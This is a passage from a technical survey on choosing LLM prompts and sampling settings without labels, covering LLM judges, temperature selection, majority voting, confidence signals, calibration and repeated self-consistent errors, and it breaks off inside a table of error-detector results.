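A judge can rank two prompts correctly without being right every time. Suppose prompts A and B disagree on 100 questions, and A is right on 70 of them and B on the other 30. If the judge recognises the right answer 87% of the time, as Claude did on Geometric, it will prefer A's answer on about 65 of the 100 questions. At Llama's accuracy of 59%, it will prefer A's answer on about 54, and B would come out ahead by chance about one time in five.

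More questions reduce that risk only if the judge does better than guessing on the questions where only one prompt gives the right answer. If a common misconception leads it to pick the right answer only 40% of the time on those questions, A wins about 46 comparisons on average, and adding more questions makes the wrong choice more likely.

This problem remains even if the judge solves each question first. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that use their own answer as a reference. They got better at grading questions they had answered correctly and worse at grading the rest, because a wrong reference led them to mark correct answers as wrong. The risk is greatest when the same model answers the questions and judges the outputs. If a prompt corrects one of the model's usual mistakes, the judge can still make that mistake and prefer the output of a worse prompt. Ranking prompts by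 agreement can also penalize such a correction.

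## Choosing the temperature and the number of samples

Someone who has a model and a prompt still has to set the temperature and the number of answers to sample for each question. Token entropy can guide the choice of temperature, at least for small models. Without labels, it is much harder to tell when extra samples will help.

### Temperature for one sample and for a vote

At each step, a model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The temperature T controls how the logits become probabilities:

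pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature (T) of 1, they have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. At T = 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so every sample is the same and a vote gives the same answer as a single sample.

A higher temperature usually makes single samples less reliable, but it can make the correct answer the most common one. This happens when the most probable line of reasoning ends in a mistake, while many less probable lines end in the right answer. Suppose a model answers two questions. At a low temperature, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. At a higher temperature, it gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 35% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 20% of the time. On average, a single sample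 is right 50% of the time at the low temperature and 47.5% at the higher one. But if we take the most common answer among many samples, the model still gets only the first question right at the low temperature, and gets both right at the higher one.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on competition maths problems. Lower temperatures tended to work better for votes over few samples, and higher temperatures for votes over more. For any given number of samples, accuracy rose to a single peak and then fell as the temperature increased. The best range of temperatures changed little beyond 32 samples.

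### The entropy turning point

Du and colleagues' method, TURN, picks a temperature for votes over many samples without using labels. It uses token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over a response. As the temperature rises, token entropy grows slowly at first and then steeply. When the researchers kept the text that the model writes at temperature 0 and measured token entropy on it at higher temperatures, the entropy stayed low. Most of the steep growth must therefore come from the different text that the model writes at high temperatures, and only part of it from flatter probabilities.

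Their explanation is that one bad token makes the next more likely. In their simulation, a model picks an improper token with probability p. After an improper token, p rises to 1 − (1 − p)^α, and after a proper one it falls to p^α, but never below its starting value. With α = 2 and a starting value of 0.1, one improper token raises p to 0.19, and a second in a row raises it to 0.34. The simulated entropy curve has the same shape as the real one, and the share of improper tokens rises quickly once the steep part begins. TURN sets the temperature at about that point, to get as much variety as possible before the text deteriorates:

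1. Pick a random question, generate one response at each temperature on a grid (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), and record the token entropy of each response.
2. Repeat this N times and average the entropies at each temperature.
3. Take the logarithm of the averages and find the first temperature at which the curve bends upwards, meaning that its second derivative becomes positive.
4. Use that temperature for majority voting. If a scorer will pick the best of several outputs instead, add 0.1, because one good output is then enough.

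The curve of log entropy against temperature bends upwards where entropy begins to grow by a larger factor at each step. For example, if the entropies at temperatures of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are 0.200, 0.240, 0.276, 0.345 and 0.518, the growth factors are 1.20, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.50. The factor starts rising after 0.7, so TURN picks 0.7.

Du and colleagues tested 13 models on 200 maths problems, using majority voting, and 13 models on 100 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any sample passed the unit tests. The models had at most nine billion parameters. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, relative to accuracy at the best temperature found using labels and 128 samples per question.

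| Temperature | Maths, majority vote | Programming, any sample passes |
|---|---|---|
| TURN's choice | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Fixed at 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

TURN is only slightly more accurate than the best fixed temperature. On the maths problems its lead is half a percentage point, and a fixed temperature of 0.7 is within the near-best range for 12 of the 13 models, the same number as for TURN's choices. But someone without labels would not know that 0.7 suits the maths problems and 0.9 the programming ones. TURN also needs fairly few samples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40 responses per temperature were enough to come within 0.2 percentage points of the best accuracy on average.

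The premise behind TURN is that accuracy under voting peaks near the temperature at which the text starts to deteriorate. Entropy can locate that temperature, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that writes coherent but wrong solutions could have the same entropy curve as one that writes correct solutions. TURN can therefore set the temperature for a given model but can't show which of two models is better. The 0.1 adjustment came from labelled maths problems, although Du and colleagues then applied it unchanged to programming.

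They also found a rough rule for choosing the temperature without measuring anything. Models with extra training on the task did best at temperatures of about 0.9 to 1.1, and general-purpose models did best at about 0.5 to 0.7.

### When one temperature suits every question

TURN gives one temperature for a whole task, but the best temperature may differ between questions. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per question at each of 12 temperatures from four small Qwen3 models. They counted a question as solved if at least one sample was right. Pooling the samples from all the temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points over using 0.6 alone, on average across five benchmarks. The pool contains about 12 times as many samples, but that may not explain the gain. On AIME 2025, a hard maths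 exam, drawing 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no more questions than drawing 1,024, once the researchers excluded correct answers with invalid reasoning.

The extra questions were ones that a model almost never gets right. On one of them, Qwen3-4B was right in two of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Luck could explain this, because if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, sampling at 0.9 would still give no correct answer about one time in seven. Two correct answers in 1,024 can't win a vote, so they are useful only if something else, such as unit tests for a program, can recognise them. Average accuracy over all samples was nearly the same at every temperature, because most of it came from easy questions that the models could solve at any setting.

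Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, examined when a mixture of temperatures is worth using, with the same measure of whether at least one sample is right. They tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on code, maths and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The best possible mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. But most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could be chosen separately for each number of samples.

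Using one intermediate temperature for all samples often works better than splitting them between two temperatures. Suppose each of two questions has a 10% chance of success per sample at its own best temperature and almost none at the other's. With ten samples per question, splitting them equally between the two temperatures gives each question five useful samples and a 41% chance of success. If an intermediate temperature gives both questions a 6% chance per sample, using it for all ten raises this to 46%. Splitting is better only if the success rate per sample at the intermediate temperature is less than about half the rate at the best temperature. Orly and colleagues found that the useful temperatures for questions of similar difficulty usually overlap enough to keep it above that level. Much easier or harder questions hardly affect the choice, because the easier ones are solved at almost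 any temperature and the harder ones at almost none.

Voting might behave differently, because it needs the right answer to be common among the samples, not just present. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence for models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed voting accuracy from 77.1% to 78.3% on grade-school maths, from 40.1% to 39.5% on harder maths, and from 59.0% to 58.7% on TruthfulQA. A single moderate temperature therefore seems a reasonable default for voting.

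On many current models, users can't set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for software developers, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error if a request includes a temperature. Gemini silently ignores the setting, and so does DeepSeek when it is reasoning, so any difference between temperatures in those cases would be noise. GPT-5.2 is an exception and accepts a temperature when reasoning is off, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's developer forum. For Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes an effort setting with five levels, from "low" to "max", in place of the sampling settings. With such models, users can still choose how much reasoning to request and how many samples to draw.

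### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent. The chance that a majority of N samples is right, for odd N, is

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The last column of the table mixes two kinds of question in equal numbers.

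| Votes | p = 60% | p = 40% | Half the questions at 85%, half at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 68% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 69% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 65% |

Nine votes raise a 60% chance of being right to about 73% but lower a 40% chance to about 27%. In the last column, accuracy rises and then falls because the first few votes bring the easy questions close to 100%, and further votes mainly make the hard ones worse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier work that found such a rise and fall with real models.

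With more than two possible answers, the correct one doesn't need 50% of the samples to win a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that 30% can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. At 30%, the correct answer will win a large vote if no wrong answer exceeds 10%, but it will lose if one wrong answer gets 40%. The guide also lists steady improvement with more samples as a general property of voting, but this holds only when the correct answer is the model's most common one.

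Real samples for the same question are close to independent, as this arithmetic assumes. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated votes by drawing each sample independently from fixed answer probabilities for each question. For five open models, the simulations reproduced nearly all the agreement among real samples when the winning answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81–93% of it on science questions and 59–78% on maths, but the GPT-4.1 samples were collected differently, which may account for part of the gap.

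### Voting on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how many questions voting harms, meaning that a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample. The study used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions with four options each. Two small models without special training for long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question about 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

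| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions that voting harms | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised the average. For example, suppose a model answers ten questions with two possible answers each, and has a 10% chance of being right on six of them and a 70% chance on the other four. Using the majority vote of nine samples instead of a single sample lowers accuracy by about 10 points on each of the six and raises it by about 20 points on each of the four, so average accuracy rises from 34% to 36%.

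Someone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart should therefore still vote, since only the average matters to them. The harm matters if the affected questions can be identified. Bahuguna estimated how much accuracy this could add by using the labels to pick the best number of votes, from 1 to 64, for each question. Accuracy reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single sample. These figures are somewhat too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score it. The corrected estimates of the gain are 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

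### The agreement gate and the entropy gate

A gate uses a few samples to decide how to handle each question. Bahuguna's agreement gate draws eight samples. If at least 75% of them give the same answer, it returns that answer, and otherwise it holds a vote over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about a tenth of a point below always voting over 64, but it used only 63% and 71% as many samples. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better than the full vote.

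This result is unsurprising given how the rule works. If six of eight samples give the answer B, then B will almost certainly win a vote over 64 too, so the gate rarely returns a different answer from the full vote. Most of the gains available with labels come from questions where the majority answer is wrong, and the gate cannot detect those.

Any such rule works well only if high agreement is a reliable sign of a right answer, and it was not. On questions where at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half the samples agreed. These two Llama groups contained only 35 and 79 questions respectively, so the result is consistent with agreement having no relation to accuracy. Bahuguna calls the failure of agreement an open problem. For Qwen, the gate recovered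 0.8% of the gain available from choosing between one sample and 64, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −89% to 68%.

The entropy gate draws four samples and averages the entropy over all their tokens. If the average is low, it returns the most common of the four answers, and otherwise it votes over 64 samples. Bahuguna tested it on the 151 questions for which token probabilities were available. Qwen scored 31.8% whether it used one sample, 64 votes or the gate. Llama scored 25.2% with one sample, and about 30.5% with either 64 votes or the gate. These results are slightly biased in the gate's favour, because Bahuguna chose its threshold on the same questions.

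This happened because Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, and only one token in each was the answer. The mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole response and 0.2237 over everything except the answer, but 0.0536 at the answer. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The whole-response average therefore measured how predictable the prose was and was almost unaffected by the model's certainty about its answer.

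### Comparing questions and comparing samples

To measure confidence at the answer token, Bahuguna sampled Qwen again, 64 times per question, and computed a margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely alternative. If this margin showed which samples to trust, samples that disagree with the majority should have smaller margins when they are wrong than when they are right.

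Even samples that disagreed with the majority answer to their question had very large margins. On 69 questions that Bahuguna held back for the test, their median margin was at least 20.4 nats, which means odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of the chosen letter. As with other long responses, the reasoning has probably settled the answer before the model gives its letter, so the margin doesn't reflect the differences between samples.

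The margin carries some information across questions. With all 198 questions pooled, 82.0% of correct samples had margins above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.2).

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model has margins of about 20 on every sample of an easy question, where 90% of its samples are right, and about 8 on every sample of a hard one, where 20% are right. Larger margins then go with correct answers overall, but on the hard question the correct samples have about the same margins as the wrong ones. Such margins can help a person decide which questions to check, but they can't improve a vote among answers to the same question.

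*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested giving more weight to confident samples in votes of eight. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe found that low entropy indicated correct responses on easier questions but not reliably on hard ones, where a better signal would be most useful.

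Bahuguna did not build a gate from the margin, and a more complex rule might still extract useful information from it. The paper also points to a more promising signal from earlier in the response. When researchers cut off a reasoning model's work partway and had it finish again, correct attempts reached the same answer more often than wrong ones.

### Corrections, limits and reasoning models

Bahuguna has revised the paper twice. In the first version, Bahuguna explained that both gates failed because confidence did not track correctness. The second version withdrew that explanation, because the entropy gate had not really measured confidence and the margin did track correctness across questions. The second version also reported that a method for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples beat a simple baseline. The third version withdrew this result after a rerun with 20 random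 seeds, in which none of the three original verdicts held often enough to count as reproduced. The shares of harmed questions did not change.

The study covers one benchmark with deliberately plausible wrong options, and Llama's accuracy with one sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The margin results come from Qwen alone. Bahuguna tried to repeat them on a second model, but 29% of the responses hit the length limit, and scoring only the rest would have favoured questions with short answers. Bahuguna also tried to include reasoning models, but their responses were too long for the budget.

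Althoubi tested reasoning models by running Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the share of GPQA Diamond questions that the 8B model got wrong in more than half of its eight samples fell from 47.0% to 33.9%. This left fewer questions where voting could do harm, but the remaining wrong answers matched each other more often. Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains why the agreement gate failed. It can't fully explain Bahuguna's results, because the models in that study had no reasoning mode.

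The gain from extra samples also depends on how many errors the model makes with a single sample. On 500 competition maths problems, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for four reasoning models, which started at about 95% or higher, and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors. Gains can also be small for agents, which take a series of actions before they answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting over ten runs added 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and nothing for Gemini.

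## How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy

The token entropy in Bahuguna's gate can reflect something besides correctness, and so can other confidence signals. This matters most when choosing a configuration, because a given level of confidence has to correspond to roughly the same accuracy for every candidate.

### How each signal is computed

The answer probability is the probability of the model's chosen answer under the answer distribution. Many commercial assistants don't report it, but decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options, return a probability for each option. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, now scores decision models partly on calibration.

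Verbal confidence is a model's own rating of how confident it is in an answer, given in response to a follow-up prompt. The rating is either a number from 0 to 100 or one of several labelled levels. This method works with any model that produces text.

P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showing a model a question with a proposed answer, such as "George Washington" for the first US president. P(True) can score a long answer as easily as a short one, whereas the probability of a long answer's own text depends heavily on how the answer is phrased.

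Self-consistency needs an extra step for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to reduce each sampled answer to a short form, then count the results. If ten answers reduce to Paris seven times, Rome twice and Berlin once, the confidence is the largest share, 0.7. Semantic entropy, which they credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), is the entropy over these groups, about 1.16 bits in this example. Ten differently worded answers that all meant Paris would have an entropy of 3.32 bits if they weren't grouped. Grouping them would reduce it to 0, as it would if they all meant Rome.

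### Calibration before and after post-training

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later found that P(True) was quite well calibrated for a model with 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

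They also found that calibration became very poor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 for one of two options becomes 0.86. But someone without labels could not tell that 2.5 was the right value. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for a similar loss of calibration in post-training.

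The pattern holds for open models too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models using expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised the calibration error by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised the error by another 2.7 points. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, regardless of the tuning dataset.

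Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why a base model's confidence would match its accuracy. Suppose the model gives its most probable answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training should remove the error. This argument requires that the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The researchers prove part of the argument and support the rest with weaker results and experiments.

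The experiments used models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated either. Both exceptions fit the explanation, because a model that needs to reason usually can't predict its answer beforehand, and post-training optimises something other than predicting text.

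Sorensen and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated. These results make that assumption more plausible for GPT-3, a base model giving short answers, than for the assistants people use now.

### Stated confidence and guessing in recent models

Some recent models state their confidence fairly accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Responses were graded with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who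 guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest models tested. Within the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

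A poor Brier score doesn't always mean poor calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24, worse than the random guesser. Flash-Lite's score is too high to be explained this way, because a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but this is a weak result because the two leading scores are equal to three decimal places.

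A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model guesses instead. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

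The published scores are enough to estimate how often three of these models were right and wrong. The last two columns leave out partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Questions attempted | Attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Ranking these three models by how many questions they attempted gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But Opus 5.5's attempt rate was 33 points higher than Argon's, while its accuracy was only 17 points higher. The tendency to guess can also change without much change in knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, but was only modestly more accurate. Ranking those two models by attempts would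 probably have put the older, less accurate one first.

### Confidence and commitment

Verbal confidence may partly measure how likely a model is to commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. A later prompt showed them their answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they rated their confidence.

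Verbal confidence ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models and four benchmarks. Answer probabilities showed no such gap on average. In the four models that answered without reasoning, answer probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, so its ratings could barely rank them.

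The gap could arise simply because a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold. Confidence would then predict the choice better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that answer probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). In several cases, a lower remainder went with more correct answers.

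This test depends on answer probability capturing most of the evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models. For these models, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of seven combinations of model and benchmark, so it may be the more useful measure. However, the gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was just as large.

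If verbal confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, a prompt template that asks for decisive answers could raise that confidence without making more answers correct. Kumaran did not compare prompt templates, so the study does not test this.

### An audit of self-consistency

Ding measured how well self-consistency, the share of a model's samples that give the most common answer, predicts correctness. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 models. Each person compared one of three pairs of configurations: the small GPT-4.1-nano against the mid-sized GPT-4.1-mini, mini answering directly against mini reasoning step by step, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice benchmark that Bahuguna used, and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each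 person drew 50 samples per question and configuration at a temperature of 1.

Self-consistency correlated positively with whether the most common answer was right in all 12 combinations of configuration and benchmark. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for mini on AIME. A rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1, so these figures make the relationship look weaker than it is. Without ties in self-consistency, the lowest and highest correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.87, but ties make the true values somewhat lower.

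On GPQA, high agreement among GPT-4.1's samples was a poor sign that its answer was correct. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results (95% interval 40% to 56%). The last column of the table is derived from Ding's averages.

| Configuration on GPQA | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority right in those | Majority right in the rest |
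|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

Agreement helped predict accuracy in every configuration, but much less for GPT-4.1 than for mini. An 80% agreement threshold also corresponded to a different accuracy in each configuration, which is a problem for any method that compares configurations by their agreement. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

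Some of the agreement may reflect an option's position and not its content. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions, with 12 correct answers for each letter, using the original order of the options and two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was in that position. Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, but with so few questions, chance could explain much of this. A bias against D can't easily explain it, since D was correct as often as every other letter in the original order. Someone without labelled answers could still shuffle the options and count agreement on an option's content instead of its letter.

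Ding also compared self-consistency with verbal confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using mini.

| Signal | Rank correlation with correctness | 95% interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.55 | 0.13 |

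The intervals overlap too much to show which measure is best. Ding could read a verbal confidence from the output on only 39 of the 50 questions, so the verbal confidence row isn't directly comparable with the others. On AIME, it was readable on only three of 50. The combination's low calibration error may be partly a coincidence, because an average of rankings is centred near the middle of the scale and mini got about half of its GPQA questions right.

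The data have other weaknesses. The runners wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, with fixed versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent (0.89 against 0.82), but both models were 48% accurate. Some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer, which would exaggerate the number of confident errors. The models are also several generations old, and the main study included no reasoning models.

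### Choosing between configurations by self-consistency

Ding tests whether agreement predicts which answers are right, but does not test whether it can be used to select a configuration. We can use the paper's averages for a small test of selection by choosing the configuration with the higher average self-consistency in each of the six comparisons.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Self-consistency | Majority accuracy | Rule's choice |
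|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano / mini | GPQA | 0.76 / 0.83 | 40% / 51% | mini, right |
| nano / mini | AIME | 0.39 / 0.51 | 23% / 32% | mini, right |
| mini direct / step by step | GPQA | 0.80 / 0.79 | 52% / 58% | direct, wrong |
| mini direct / step by step | AIME | 0.58 / 0.61 | 36% / 44% | step by step, right |
| mini / GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.82 / 0.89 | 52% / 48% | GPT-4.1, wrong |
| mini / GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 / 0.46 | 24% / 17% | tie |

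The rule is right three times, wrong twice and undecided once. If a coin toss settles the tie, the rule's choices have an average accuracy of 41.3%, compared with 39.8% for random choice and 43.5% for the oracle choice. The rule therefore closes 40% of the gap between random choice and the oracle choice.

Six comparisons are too few to give a reliable success rate, particularly since mini appears in all of them. The two mistakes are also uncertain, because direct answering won on self-consistency by only 0.01, and the difference in accuracy between mini and GPT-4.1 disappeared in the repeat with fixed versions. But that repeat doesn't support the rule either, since a lead of 0.07 in self-consistency came with no gain in accuracy.

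A smaller check on Claude models gave a similar result. Ding drew ten samples per question from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 48 GPQA questions. Opus was the most self-consistent, at 0.94, so someone following the rule would choose it. But its majority answer was correct on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet, a difference of only two questions.

### Where the signals helped

Self-consistency picked the better configuration on both benchmarks when one model was clearly weaker, as nano was. It was least useful when the candidates had similar accuracy but one gave more consistent answers. High self-consistency throughout a dataset is therefore a warning, visible without labels, that the measure can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

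The correlation between agreement and correctness was also higher on AIME, which has open answers, than on GPQA, which is multiple choice, for each of the six configurations. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time with GPQA's four options but only once in a thousand with AIME's possible answers, so wrong answers are less likely to agree by chance on AIME. Answer probabilities and semantic confidence worked best for a base model giving short answers, where confidence can be close to accuracy without correction.

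Agreement was more reliable for saving samples than for judging answers. In a simulation on the existing samples, Ding stopped sampling each question once there was a clear consensus. This cut the average from 50 samples per question to 19.8 without changing the majority vote's error rate. As with Bahuguna's agreement gate, the saving only requires agreement to be a good predictor of which answer will win the vote.

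Ding also simulated sending questions with low agreement from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. Choosing questions by agreement worked better than choosing them at random, but the best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% for using mini on every question. Sending questions on can help only if the next model is more likely to answer them correctly, and in these data GPT-4.1 was usually no better than mini.

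## Wrong answers that a model repeats

On hard science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was often wrong even when most of its samples agreed. This can happen when a model has learned something false. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia with probability 0.99, and Ottawa as the capital of Canada with the same probability. On either question, 15 samples will all match about 86% of the time. When they do, self-consistency is 1.0 and entropy is 0 for both answers, so no calculation on the samples can separate the wrong answer from the right one. Taking more samples would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same probability for each answer.

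### Detecting repeated errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 samples at temperature 0.5. It classes a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

Among nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA), but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes as models get larger, so checking whether a model's answers agree can reveal fewer of the mistakes as a proportion of the total.

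Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector. Three need no training: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), and semantic entropy over ten samples. The fourth is a probe, a small network trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's hidden states (its internal activations). They tested how well each detector separated right answers from inconsistent errors, and then from the same number of self-consistent errors. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

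| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
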